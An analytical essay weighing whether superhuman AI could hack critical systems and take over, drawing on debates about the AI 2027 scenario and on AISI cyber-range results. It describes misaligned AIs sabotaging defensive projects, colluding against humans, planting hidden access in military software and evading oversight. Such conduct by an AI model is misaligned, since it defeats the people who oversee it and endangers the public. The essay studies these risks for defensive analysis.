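The same reasoning applies to AI that anyone can download and run. Alexander estimates that the best open-source AIs are a year or two behind those of the leading companies. If takeoff takes a year or two, open-source AIs would be only somewhat better than the best models of 2025 when the leading AIs passed human level, so they would not be much of a check on the leading AIs. He also expects that once AI becomes good at cyberwarfare, governments will press companies not to release open models that people could misuse for hacking.

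Buterin wants the opposite policy, with capable AI spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. But he agrees with the pessimists that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead" and nobody else keeps up. He and Alexander expect different takeoffs, so they could agree on every fact about software and still disagree about whether defenders would have comparable AI.

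In 2026 the scenario's publisher, AI Futures, wrote that events would run much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on the speed of takeoff than on the date. The date still matters to the extent that people use the extra time to prepare. Buterin says his arguments become stronger if superhuman AI arrives later, and Kokotajlo agrees that a later date leaves more room to develop and deploy defences.

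### How much a lead of six months is worth

Kokotajlo concedes to Buterin that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy the misaligned AIs might use, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare quickly enough. But he fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the defenders hadn't considered or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the most advanced AI throughout the takeoff.

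A six-month lead sounds short because we are used to human working speeds. The table multiplies the lead by speeds that the scenario gives or implies, to show how many years of human-speed work one copy of the AI could do before a rival caught up.

| Lead | 30 times human speed (Agent-3, March 2027) | 50 times (Agent-4, September 2027) | 200 times (Agent-5, first half of 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
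| 1 month | 2.5 years | 4 years | 17 years |
| 3 months | 7.5 years | 12.5 years | 50 years |
| 6 months | 15 years | 25 years | 100 years |

These figures overstate the lead in ability, because the rival's copies are working too and because, in the scenario, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits what all this work achieves. But they do explain why Kokotajlo puts the threshold somewhere between three and six months.

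Tom Davidson, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, thought a six-month delay "seems fine", because both the physical defences and the takeover would take years to roll out. The scenario's dates support him. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027 and Consensus-1 attacks in mid-2030, so a friendly AI that reached the same level six months later than OpenBrain would have about two years to prepare.

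Davidson's point is strongest for air filters and drones and weakest for hacking, because software can be attacked or repaired without waiting for factories to build anything. An AI with a working exploit could use it during the six months, but it might gain less than we would expect. In late 2027 Agent-5 considers an open coup and decides against it, because the humans could probably still "pull the plug". An AI that took control of every network in 2028 would still depend on people to run the power stations, and those people would now know it was dangerous.

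When defenders repair software before an attack, the result depends on how close to flawless their AI can make it, not on how far that AI is behind the attacker's. In the example of the program with 100 flaws, even a perfect attacker almost always failed against a defender who had found 99.99% of them, and that defender's AI could be six months behind the attacker's.

The size of the lead also depends on security at the AI companies. In AI 2027, DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain for much of the year because it stole Agent-2. If no spy could break into an AI company, the leader would probably be further ahead and everyone else's defences would be worse. So someone who thinks software is full of holes has a reason to expect shorter leads. That belief strengthens premise 3, that the systems that matter contain flaws the AI could find, but it weakens premise 4.

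### Whether any of the strong AIs would be on the defenders' side

A rival AI one month behind the leader would not help defenders if it is also misaligned. Buterin suggests that people could resist a superhuman persuader with a slightly weaker AI that is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replies that in this ending nobody ever learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. Some academics or small companies might discover how in 2028, but that would be too late, and the leading AIs might sabotage them through regulation or distractions. DeepCent could perhaps build a strong enough AI, but it raced as hard as OpenBrain, and American leaders would have good reason not to trust a Chinese adviser.

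He adds that the extra work needed to build an aligned AI would probably set a company back by more than three months, and he would like a friendly rival to be no further behind the leader than that. So on his view, the companies close enough to the leader to help defenders would mostly be ones that had skipped this work. This argument depends on alignment and on the size of the lead, and a survey of software flaws would not affect either.

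Alignment also affects premise 4 through sabotage. If the only strong AIs are misaligned, people would have to ask those same AIs for defences. Demski pointed out that if a defence would block a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. He thinks having hundreds of competing companies might not help much, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

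Davidson replied that sabotage is risky for the AI, because people might notice that it had missed an idea it should have had and train the tendency away. As a test, he proposed that OpenBrain's employees ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for another 50. A great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be a reason to suspect sabotage.

Kokotajlo thought the humans would not manage to act on such evidence. He compared them with the public today, which doesn't want OpenAI to gain enormous unaccountable power. Independent experts could list the ten best reforms to prevent this. He suspects OpenAI is doing none of them, but nobody can tell for certain whether the company is behaving badly or just has other priorities. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that mattered.

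Lukas Finnveden, who has written about offering deals to AIs, objected to the comparison. He argued that a few charities have little influence over OpenAI, but all of civil society and the American government together would have a lot, and that OpenBrain's staff would have that kind of power over their own AI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if the whole company were suspicious of the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted Agent-5 and a few worried employees below them. They still disagreed about how people in a company behave when the evidence is ambiguous.

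Security software may be one of the easier products to check for sabotage, because people can test a repaired program and ask a different AI to attack it. These checks are weaker if every available AI is misaligned, or if the company has put the suspect AI in charge of its security, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4.

### Would misaligned AIs help each other?

If several misaligned AIs existed, people might play them off against each other. Finnveden thinks the AIs would probably cooperate instead to overthrow humanity and share the gains, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the scenario. In that case, having many strong AIs would not help the defenders.

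Davidson asked why the AIs would collude with each other rather than with people. A single AI that sided with humans could expose all the others. Humans could also make credible promises through legal institutions, while other AIs would have trouble trusting one that was already lying and breaking the law to seize power. People might not need to offer much if the AI valued its first resources far more than later ones. Another commenter suggested that an AI might prefer getting 80% of the future's resources from humanity to splitting them three ways with its rivals.

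Finnveden favours trying such deals but doubts they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thinks humans probably wouldn't offer a large share of the future, even if that would save them. He also thinks very capable AIs could probably find ways to communicate, and that beyond some level of capability people couldn't judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson came to accept that superintelligent AIs would become competent enough to pursue useful deals and that humans might well not, but he still thought people could make a credible offer without involving all of humanity.

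AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario more favorable to defenders. OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind, and one of them has an AI, Elara-3, that turns out to be aligned. OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal it and then joins forces with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. Agent-4 later plants hidden access in the military software of countries whose security can't stop it, but neither AI can get into any country's nuclear command systems. They estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and negotiate a deal that leaves humans Earth and a quarter of space.

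The story shows that its writers can imagine a vastly superhuman hacker failing to break into the systems it would most like to control, though as fiction it isn't evidence that nuclear systems would withstand such an attack. The lead author, Steven, says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He also thinks the misaligned AIs would eventually have won if Elara-3 had not overtaken them so soon, because they would have concentrated on whichever fields most favoured attackers. The outcome depended on Elara-3's lead and on one aligned AI having most of America's computing power.

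### Concentration of power

Even if other companies start out close to the leader, they may not stay independent. Kokotajlo imagines that during 2028 the leading AI companies buy, partner with or crush their competitors. He uses this to answer Buterin's charge of inconsistency. The advanced technologies of 2029 exist in the scenario, but nearly all the AIs that develop them belong to OpenBrain or DeepCent, so the technologies don't help anyone resisting those AIs.

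Buterin and Kokotajlo both reject the idea that the only way forward is to build a single dominant AI and make sure it is aligned. Davidson concludes from Buterin's view that if only one company solves alignment, we are better off if the companies have not merged into one project. Kokotajlo would prefer international agreements on developing advanced AI. The dispute is about politics and markets, including whether companies merge in 2028, which does not depend on how many flaws their products contain.

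Kokotajlo also gives an example in which computer security is nearly perfect and people lose anyway. He supposes that France's power grid and network can resist superintelligent hacking. This could prevent a sudden, total victory by Consensus-1, but France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. Finnveden suggested that Buterin's hope of locally run security was meant to address this problem by ensuring that no single AI controlled every force. He doubted that AI police forces could match a national AI military, and feared that separate AIs might all turn out misaligned and collude. Kokotajlo's forecast of defeat, like Yudkowsky and Soares's, would hold even if some important systems proved unhackable, since in his scenario the catastrophe comes from concentrated power rather than an ability to hack anything.

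### Getting the defences built

Before reading Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky commented on the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI if progress is gradual. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after the Covid-19 pandemic, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, or invest massively in early defences.

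He argues that a defence can be possible and affordable but still missing when people need it. This is a belief about institutions, and it needs no assumption about superhuman AI. But neither of his examples comes from computer security, where companies have a commercial reason to look for flaws before release. Any belief about how quickly ordinary organisations install the resulting patches would be a separate belief about security.

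Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures are unrealistic today on a short timeline, but replies that the scenario has technologies far beyond ours within four years. He also thinks the defenses could be imperfect, since a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position. His argument requires even less of software, where only the systems that keep people alive need secure code.

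Attackers and defenders might not benefit equally from equally intelligent AIs. Barten and Martin argue that a defensive AI would have to obey the law because its owners are legally liable. A security company's AI might be able to act only on its clients' servers, and a police AI only after someone had broken a law on its territory. An attacking AI could copy itself to any server it hacked and pay people with stolen money. But defenders would have legal access to money and staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Barten and Martin conclude that the balance remains uncertain and that several competing AIs could still be an existential threat even if someone solved alignment.

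### Does offence beat defence?

Another commenter asked what alternatives there were to one dominant AI. Kokotajlo said he thinks international coordination could work even if "offense generally beats defense". He believes it does, "in the relevant sense", for matters involving AI. This sounds like a belief about security. At first it is hard to reconcile with his concession that a rival friendly AI could foil any particular attack, because if defenders can stop every attack we name, it isn't obvious why attackers should generally win.

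The two statements can both be true because, as with the ten routes to power, the attacker needs only one route to work. A friendly AI with a 95% chance of stopping each of 20 independent attacks would probably stop any given attack, but would have only a 36% chance of stopping them all. Barten and Martin similarly warn that if an offensive victory in any single field were enough for a takeover, successful defences in every other field would not prevent it.

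On this reading, Kokotajlo's remark is about takeover as a whole and implies little about whether an AI could break into a particular well-built system. His France example fits this reading well, because the country falls even though its grid holds. He may also have meant that attack is easier than defense within computer security itself, but he gave no argument for that, and the literature doesn't settle it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes AI's possible effects on that balance as significant and difficult to measure.

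It would help to know whether Kokotajlo thinks attackers would still get into the systems they needed if the friendly AI were as capable as the hostile one, had the same resources and started work on the same day. If he does, he holds a belief about computer security that Buterin's claim about bug-free critical code directly contradicts. If he thinks the friendly AI could protect those systems, he and Buterin agree about software, and his pessimism comes from doubting that such an AI will exist in time.

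## Views on cyber attack and defence that do not assume superhuman AI

Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo all expect superhuman AI and doubt that defences would save people from it, so we can't tell from views like theirs alone whether people can hold one belief without the other. Better evidence comes from people whose fear of AI hacking doesn't rely on superintelligence, and from people who expect AI to become very capable but still think defenders will do well. Both groups include people who work in computer security.

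### Old systems and late patches

Much of the pessimism among security professionals concerns weaknesses that are decades old. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body, made them a main theme of its report on the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Energy companies and other critical services still run old systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began with attackers exploiting a public-facing program, sending deceptive messages, using somebody's genuine login details or breaking in through a remote-access service. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames "years of technical debt", meaning maintenance that organisations kept putting off. AI lets attackers find these weaknesses faster and more cheaply, but exploiting some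 of them, such as default passwords, doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone explain why organisations leave such weaknesses in place. They call companies such as Google "leading-edge" because these companies take security seriously and have the money and staff to respond to new threats. "Trailing-edge" organisations rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install patches late. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

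Neglecting security can be a reasonable gamble for a company. Until recently, an attack needed skilled people at many steps. Such people are scarce, can often earn a good living legally, and risk arrest if they take part. Most badly defended companies have escaped because there were too few attackers to target them all.

Suppose that breaking into a small manufacturer takes $10,000 worth of a hacker's time and brings in $4,000 on average, so the attack would lose money. If an AI no better at hacking than that person can do the same work for $200, the attack becomes profitable even though the company's defences have not changed. Murphy and Stone expect this to happen to many companies at once. They also expect AI to make attackers harder to trace, since investigators rely on human habits such as working hours and reused code.

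AI also gives defenders less time. In 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch, the WannaCry ransomware encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Equifax heard in March of that year about the flaw later used to break into its systems, and patched most of them within days. It missed one old web application because it relied on employees to know which software each application used. The attackers got in on 13 May, and Equifax didn't notice until the end of July. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching tools and an accurate inventory.

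Attackers used to need time to turn the public description of a flaw into a working exploit. While building a test of AI hacking, a researcher exploited several serious flaws within hours with the help of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model released in 2024, using only the flaws' public descriptions and the software's change history. A patch can also show attackers where to look for similar flaws. In 2025, days after Microsoft announced a patch for its file-sharing tool SharePoint, Chinese state hackers were exploiting a related flaw that the company hadn't yet fixed.

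In Murphy and Stone's argument, trailing-edge organisations lose mainly because they put so little into defence, and almost any attacker beats a defender who isn't trying. This doesn't depend on offense-dominance, or on attackers being far more skilled. The argument therefore supports a belief that AI will be able to hack a great many organisations, but has little bearing on whether AI could hack a system whose owner spends heavily on protecting it. Hacking the poorly defended organisations would be very useful to an AI that only wanted money. AI might also get into some power stations, if the NCSC is right about the energy sector, but the controls of nuclear weapons are presumably better protected.

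The argument depends on two assumptions about AI, which a footnote lists. AI capabilities must keep growing, and criminals must be able to get hold of AI that will help them. The text acknowledges that people may contest these assumptions, and cites *AI 2027* as one forecast that shares them. But the argument does not require AI that is better than the best human hackers.

They are also more hopeful about the long run, because they expect AI review to reduce the number of flaws in each line of new code. However, most code in use is already written, and AI is much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. AI could keep track of an organisation's machines, and might well have found Equifax's forgotten application. They doubt that writing patches faster would help most organisations much, because software makers are already fairly quick. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for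 zero-days, claims that makers fixed about 97% of the flaws it found before its publication deadline, normally 90 days. The long delay comes afterwards, when each organisation has to install the patch without breaking anything.

### Attackers can let AI act more freely

Fear of breaking things is also central to an argument that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). It concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon began with a maxim he credits to Halvar Flake, a security researcher, which is that attackers face only technical problems and defenders face only political ones.

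An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an attacker's AI can try thousands of variations and know when one succeeds. A defender often gets no such signal, because a successful defence may look the same as a day without attacks. Defenders also have to change systems that people are using. A patch might cut off employees who work from home, or a new firewall rule might stop the company from taking orders. Chismon remarks that to some directors, a defensive mistake that takes down the company's computers looks much like an attack, except that they can complain to the defender. Somebody therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows defenders down to human speed even if their AI is as good as the attacker's.

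Chismon's pessimism comes from how organisations work, and it would apply even if attackers and defenders had equally capable AI. But better AI might weaken the argument. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon wants research into ways of proving that a supposedly low-risk action is low-risk. For example, an AI might analyse a program and show every network connection it could make. With that proof, an organisation could safely block all other connections without asking a person to approve each change, and attackers' freedom to experiment would matter less.

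The problem is also smaller before software is in use, when defenders can attack a test copy without harming anyone. Chismon accepts that offensive techniques can be automated safely this way. Buterin expects AI to remove the bugs from critical code at this stage, so Chismon could be right about running a network and Buterin about building the software for it.

Other security specialists think Chismon exaggerates attackers' freedom. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out that criminals can't simply let an agent loose. If it scans the wrong target or leaves evidence, its operator may go to prison, whereas an engineer whose AI breaks a company's remote access usually risks discipline or a lawsuit. This is a good reply for criminals, but it is much weaker for hackers working for a government that protects them, and it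 doesn't apply to a misaligned AI acting on its own, which can't be arrested. Even for criminals, it would be weaker if Murphy and Stone are right that AI will make attacks harder to trace.

NCC Group, a security consultancy, replies differently. It argues that attackers have to hide what they are doing while defenders can openly use the most capable models, so defenders broadly have better AI, even if they can't let it do as much. Chismon's own agency, the NCSC, has also sounded more hopeful. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents work with the NCSC on how organisations could keep "a defender advantage" as AI improves, by hardening systems, detecting intruders sooner and automating some responses. Another NCSC official, Chichester, said that "attackers aren't omnipotent", according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity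 For Security Teams*.

It is too early to say who is right. Martin reports that by late September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. This is only weak evidence against the gloomier forecasts, since an intruder can go unnoticed for months, as happened at Equifax. The lack of a visible rise is also consistent with the attackers Krell describes being more cautious than Chismon supposes.

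### Arguments that were there before AI

Chismon's argument has a predecessor in Andrew Lohn's review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that favour attackers and nine that favour defenders, and asked how AI might change each. The arguments for attackers include that defenders have more bureaucracy and need their systems to be reliable, that attackers choose their victim, moment and goal, and that targets are easy to find. The arguments for defenders include that they control which systems to run, can watch their own networks and recover from damage, and outnumber attackers, and that attacks take time and risk escalation.

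The arguments that attackers need only one success and that they must get through all the defences are both right, because having many entrances helps the attacker while having several layers helps the defender. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and each has a 2% chance of falling for a deceptive email. There is an 87% chance that at least one will. But if the attacker then has to get past four internal barriers, with a 50% chance at each, its overall chance of reaching its goal is only about 5%. A more skilled attacker with a 90% chance at each barrier would succeed about 57% of the time. With enough employees to try, the extra skill matters mostly after the attacker is inside.

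Lohn considered five degrees of AI progress, from no change through reliable and expert AI to systems that reach, and then break, hard limits. He identified 44 likely effects and concluded that the subject is too varied for a single answer. AI would help attackers in some respects and defenders in others, and would leave some things unchanged. Scholars have argued for decades about which side has the advantage without AI. Lohn thinks they lean towards the view that attackers do, but there is no consensus, and even basic quantities are uncertain. He had earlier found estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differed by a factor of about a million.

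The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, also leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. People disagreed about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace before anyone applied the question to AI, so at least some of their views can't have come from expecting superhuman AI.

### Dangerous for a while, then safer

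Several writers expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, a May 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier predicts a flood of break-ins and software updates. Many systems can't be patched, many others won't be, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. But he expects AI to keep getting better at writing secure software and developers to use it routinely to remove flaws, so he thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage.

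Schneier's short-term fears don't depend on superhuman AI, or even on the best AI available. He notes that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, on Schneier on Security, he says that most of today's AI systems can carry out cyberattacks automatically. He worries about people who gain the ability to hack without belonging to any profession that would teach them when not to use it.

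Schneier's long-term optimism is about AI-assisted defenders facing AI-assisted attackers. He says that the hundreds of flaws Mozilla found in its Firefox browser with Mythos are gone for good now that developers have fixed them. But his argument doesn't cover a case in which one side's AI is years ahead of the other's. Yudkowsky could accept Schneier's forecast for evenly matched sides and still expect a superintelligence to win, because he expects it to outmatch the defenders.

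The economist Robin Hanson is gloomier about the near future. In *The Coming Hackastrophe*, a spring 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that people have known for decades how to build fairly secure software, but developers were usually in too much of a hurry to sell their products. As a result, most systems are full of holes, and they have stayed safe only because finding and exploiting those holes took human effort. AI now does this work far better. Hanson uses the phrase "Attack beats defense" to sum up what computer security experts have told him, which is that insecure systems are much easier to attack than to patch.

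He expects a period of perhaps a few years in which attackers can cheaply hack most software. Companies would withdraw some products, remove features from others, and rewrite their programs with more secure designs. AI could help with the rewriting, although there isn't much secure software for it to learn from. One reader objected that AI could protect faulty software in the meantime by watching for unusual activity and blocking it. Another said his firm was planning for the possibility that every PC connected to the internet would be down for months.

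Hanson is also sceptical of fast takeoff. In an online debate that began in 2008 and was later published as a book, he argued against Yudkowsky's view that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. He therefore seems to combine doubt about a sudden superintelligence with an expectation of severe hacking. However, the post doesn't mention takeoff, so this inference combines two pieces written many years apart. His claim is also weaker than the hack-anything claim, because it covers "most" software for a limited period, and he thinks careful developers can write secure programs.

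Hanson assumes that AI is much better than people at one task, finding and exploiting flaws. He took his view of attack and defence from security experts rather than inferring it from a general theory of intelligence. He would have little reason to withdraw his warning if he learned that AI would never surpass people at science or persuasion.

### A very large number of human-level AIs

Of the arguments that do not assume superintelligence, Karnofsky's has the most extreme conclusion, that AI could defeat humanity. In his 2022 post on Cold Takes, he supposes that each AI has roughly the abilities of a skilled person working remotely at a computer. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so a company that had just built such a system could run an enormous number of copies.

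He bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the AI takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is the same as running about 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more computers, and could study how to run themselves more efficiently, so their numbers might soon reach billions.

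Karnofsky compares the threat from AI to that from a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such a population even if none of them were smarter than we are. To the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, he replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to cooperate against us. The important comparison would then be between the total number and resources of AIs and those of people.

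Karnofsky's argument still assumes a great deal about AI capability. The AIs have to be able to do nearly everything a remote worker can, including research and planning, at the level of unusually well-paid professionals. They also have to coordinate in enormous numbers, which Karnofsky simply stipulates. If one copy in a thousand worked on hacking, that would be 300,000 expert hackers who never slept. Each AI would be only human-level, but together they might meet Bostrom's definition of a hacking superpower, which compares an AI with the rest of civilisation. A critic can therefore answer Karnofsky by doubting that AI will be able to do every remote job, but not merely by doubting that any single AI will surpass people.

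Hacking plays a smaller part in Karnofsky's argument than in Bostrom's. He thinks that if people restricted AI to a few computers, one AI that found enough security holes could copy itself onto other machines and start making money. He calls this a big concern given the state of cybersecurity. His evidence is a list of serious breaches, a collection of quotations and a cartoon about bad software, and he admits that some of it isn't rigorous. He is more cautious about harder tasks, such as taking control of people's weapons. He thinks this is potentially possible if the AIs greatly outnumber the people working on cybersecurity and can coordinate with the AIs helping those people, but he doesn't say that software is impossible to protect.

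### Who believes what

The table compares these writers with those who argued over *AI 2027*. A dash means that the argument discussed above doesn't answer the question.

| Who | Do they expect superhuman AI? | Whom AI favours in the short term | Whom AI favours in the long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Mixed: weak AI fixes many superficial flaws | Attackers |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | — | Attackers, though perhaps only for takeover as a whole |
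| Buterin | Assumes it for the sake of argument | Attackers, if only they have the tools | Defenders |
| Karnofsky | His argument doesn't need it | Attackers, if AIs cooperate against people | — |
| Hanson | Doubts a fast takeoff | Attackers | Defenders, once firms have rewritten their software |
| Schneier | Expects continued improvement | Attackers | Defenders |
| Murphy and Stone | Assume continued improvement | Attackers, against trailing-edge organisations | Defenders |
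| Chismon | — | Attackers | Open, pending research |
| Lohn | Considers several levels of AI | No single answer | No single answer |
| NCC Group | Expects slight gains | Defenders have some advantages | — |

The table shows that the two beliefs don't always go together, but the people in it aren't a random sample, so we can't use it to estimate how often they do. Hanson, Schneier, Chismon, and Murphy and Stone all expect attackers to gain in the near future without relying on superhuman AI. Buterin grants superhuman AI but expects defenders to win in the end.

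In the long-term column, by contrast, the only people who expect attackers to keep their advantage are Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo, who all expect superhuman AI. The others who give a long-term forecast think defenders will catch up. This suggests that short-term pessimism may come from the state of software and organisations, while permanent pessimism may depend on expecting AI to become far more capable than the defenders. Three people are too few to establish that, and some security specialists may well expect attackers to have a permanent advantage on other grounds. The commenter with 25 years of security experience, who has seen skilled testers get into almost every network, might be one.

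### Does optimism about defence come from doubting superhuman AI?

If someone trusts defences only because they doubt that AI will become superhuman, their optimism should disappear once they come to expect superhuman AI.

Schneier, by contrast, expects defenders to win because AI will get better at writing secure software. If AI stopped improving at its 2026 level, the dangerous period he describes might continue. Murphy and Stone's long-term hopes also depend partly on better AI. So do Buterin's, since his 100 million superintelligent programmers are supposed to make critical code safe. For all of them, more capable AI is a reason to trust defences, provided defenders can use it.

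NCC Group is harder to classify because only part of its view assumes modest AI. It expects AI to make everything slightly faster and slightly better, and someone who expected much more from AI might think it should be more worried. But its point that defenders can openly use the best models applies whether those models are weak or strong, as long as the companies that make them know who their customers are. The point would fail if criminals could download equally good models or if the attacker were the AI itself.

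Narayanan and Kapoor, who want safety efforts to focus on power rather than capability, are a better test because they do reject the idea that AI will become superintelligent. They expect it to change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. Some of the confidence their view gives in cyber defences must depend on that forecast. If AI improves gradually, organisations have years to replace old systems and learn from the first attacks. In a one-year takeoff they would not have that time, and a reader who trusted defences only for this reason would have to reconsider.

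Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power gives a second reason for confidence, one that could hold even if they changed their minds about how capable AI will become. Someone who accepted the distinction could expect superhuman hackers and still hope to keep them from taking control. But it offers little reassurance about hacking, which turns capability into power unusually quickly. To rely on it here, Narayanan and Kapoor would need reasons to believe that people can keep dangerous AIs away from important networks, or limit what an intruder can do after getting in. Those are beliefs about computer security, and a record of AIs escaping their developers' restrictions would count against them.

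## What the cyber results of 2025 and 2026 bear on

When an AI breaks into a test network, this could be evidence of AI's general ability, of offense-dominance or of a capability gap. If the AI fails, the target may have so few flaws that more skill would not help. To choose between these explanations we need to know who was defending, but most of the tests in 2025 and 2026 had no defenders.

### Attacks on networks that nobody defended

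Britain's AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

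Mythos began with access to the network, which had no defensive software and no staff watching it. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell whether the model could get into well-defended ones. The result is good evidence that AI can now carry out long attacks by itself, but almost no evidence about the offense-defense balance, because there was no defender whose effort we could compare with the attacker's.

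In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a difference at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The results on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, make a real improvement more likely. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the April version got stuck in the office part of the network.

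AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also estimates the speed of progress. AISI gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and measures each task by the time a human expert would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which implies growth of nearly sixfold a year rather than nearly threefold. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

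AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. This limit leads its results to understate what the models can do. But only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and there are few human timings for those. Mythos completed all six every time, so they can no longer measure how good the best models are. AISI says it is unclear whether the latest jump is the start of a faster trend.

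None of these tests was likely to find a limit on what AI can hack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on AISI's two simulated networks. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use brought roughly the same gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau. But the people who built the networks had put a chain of vulnerabilities leading to the goal in each one, so the models were never tested on a network without one.

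### A hardened network without a planted route

AISI's later network, Zero Energy, comes closer to that. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) explains that nobody planted a way in.

The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. It has separate Windows domains for offices, management and research, and administrators must use a dedicated workstation. Traffic inside the network is signed or encrypted, and automatic software protects individual machines. The models started on a computer connected to the network, without login details. They had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's main administrator.

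Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

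GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, an attack that brings in a few thousand dollars would easily pay for itself, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks on small victims profitable in this way. AISI tested the model with its safeguards switched off, so a criminal using the public version would also need to get around them.

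AISI lists many other reasons not to generalise. No staff or AI responded to the attack. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and the network, unusually, had no cloud services. A misconfigured router also let the models make connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

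That mistake makes the result a weaker measure of AI ability, because the models had an easier start than AISI intended. It is also a small piece of evidence about security, since specialists who set out to build a hardened network, with help from the government's cyber agency, accidentally left a vulnerability in it.

The comparison between models is more informative than the success itself. Sol failed every time and the two Astras succeeded every time against the same network, so the difference came from the attacker. This clearly shows a capability gap deciding a contest while the defences stayed fixed. A test in which one copy of Astra spent a week securing the network before another copy attacked it would show more about the balance between equally capable attackers and defenders.

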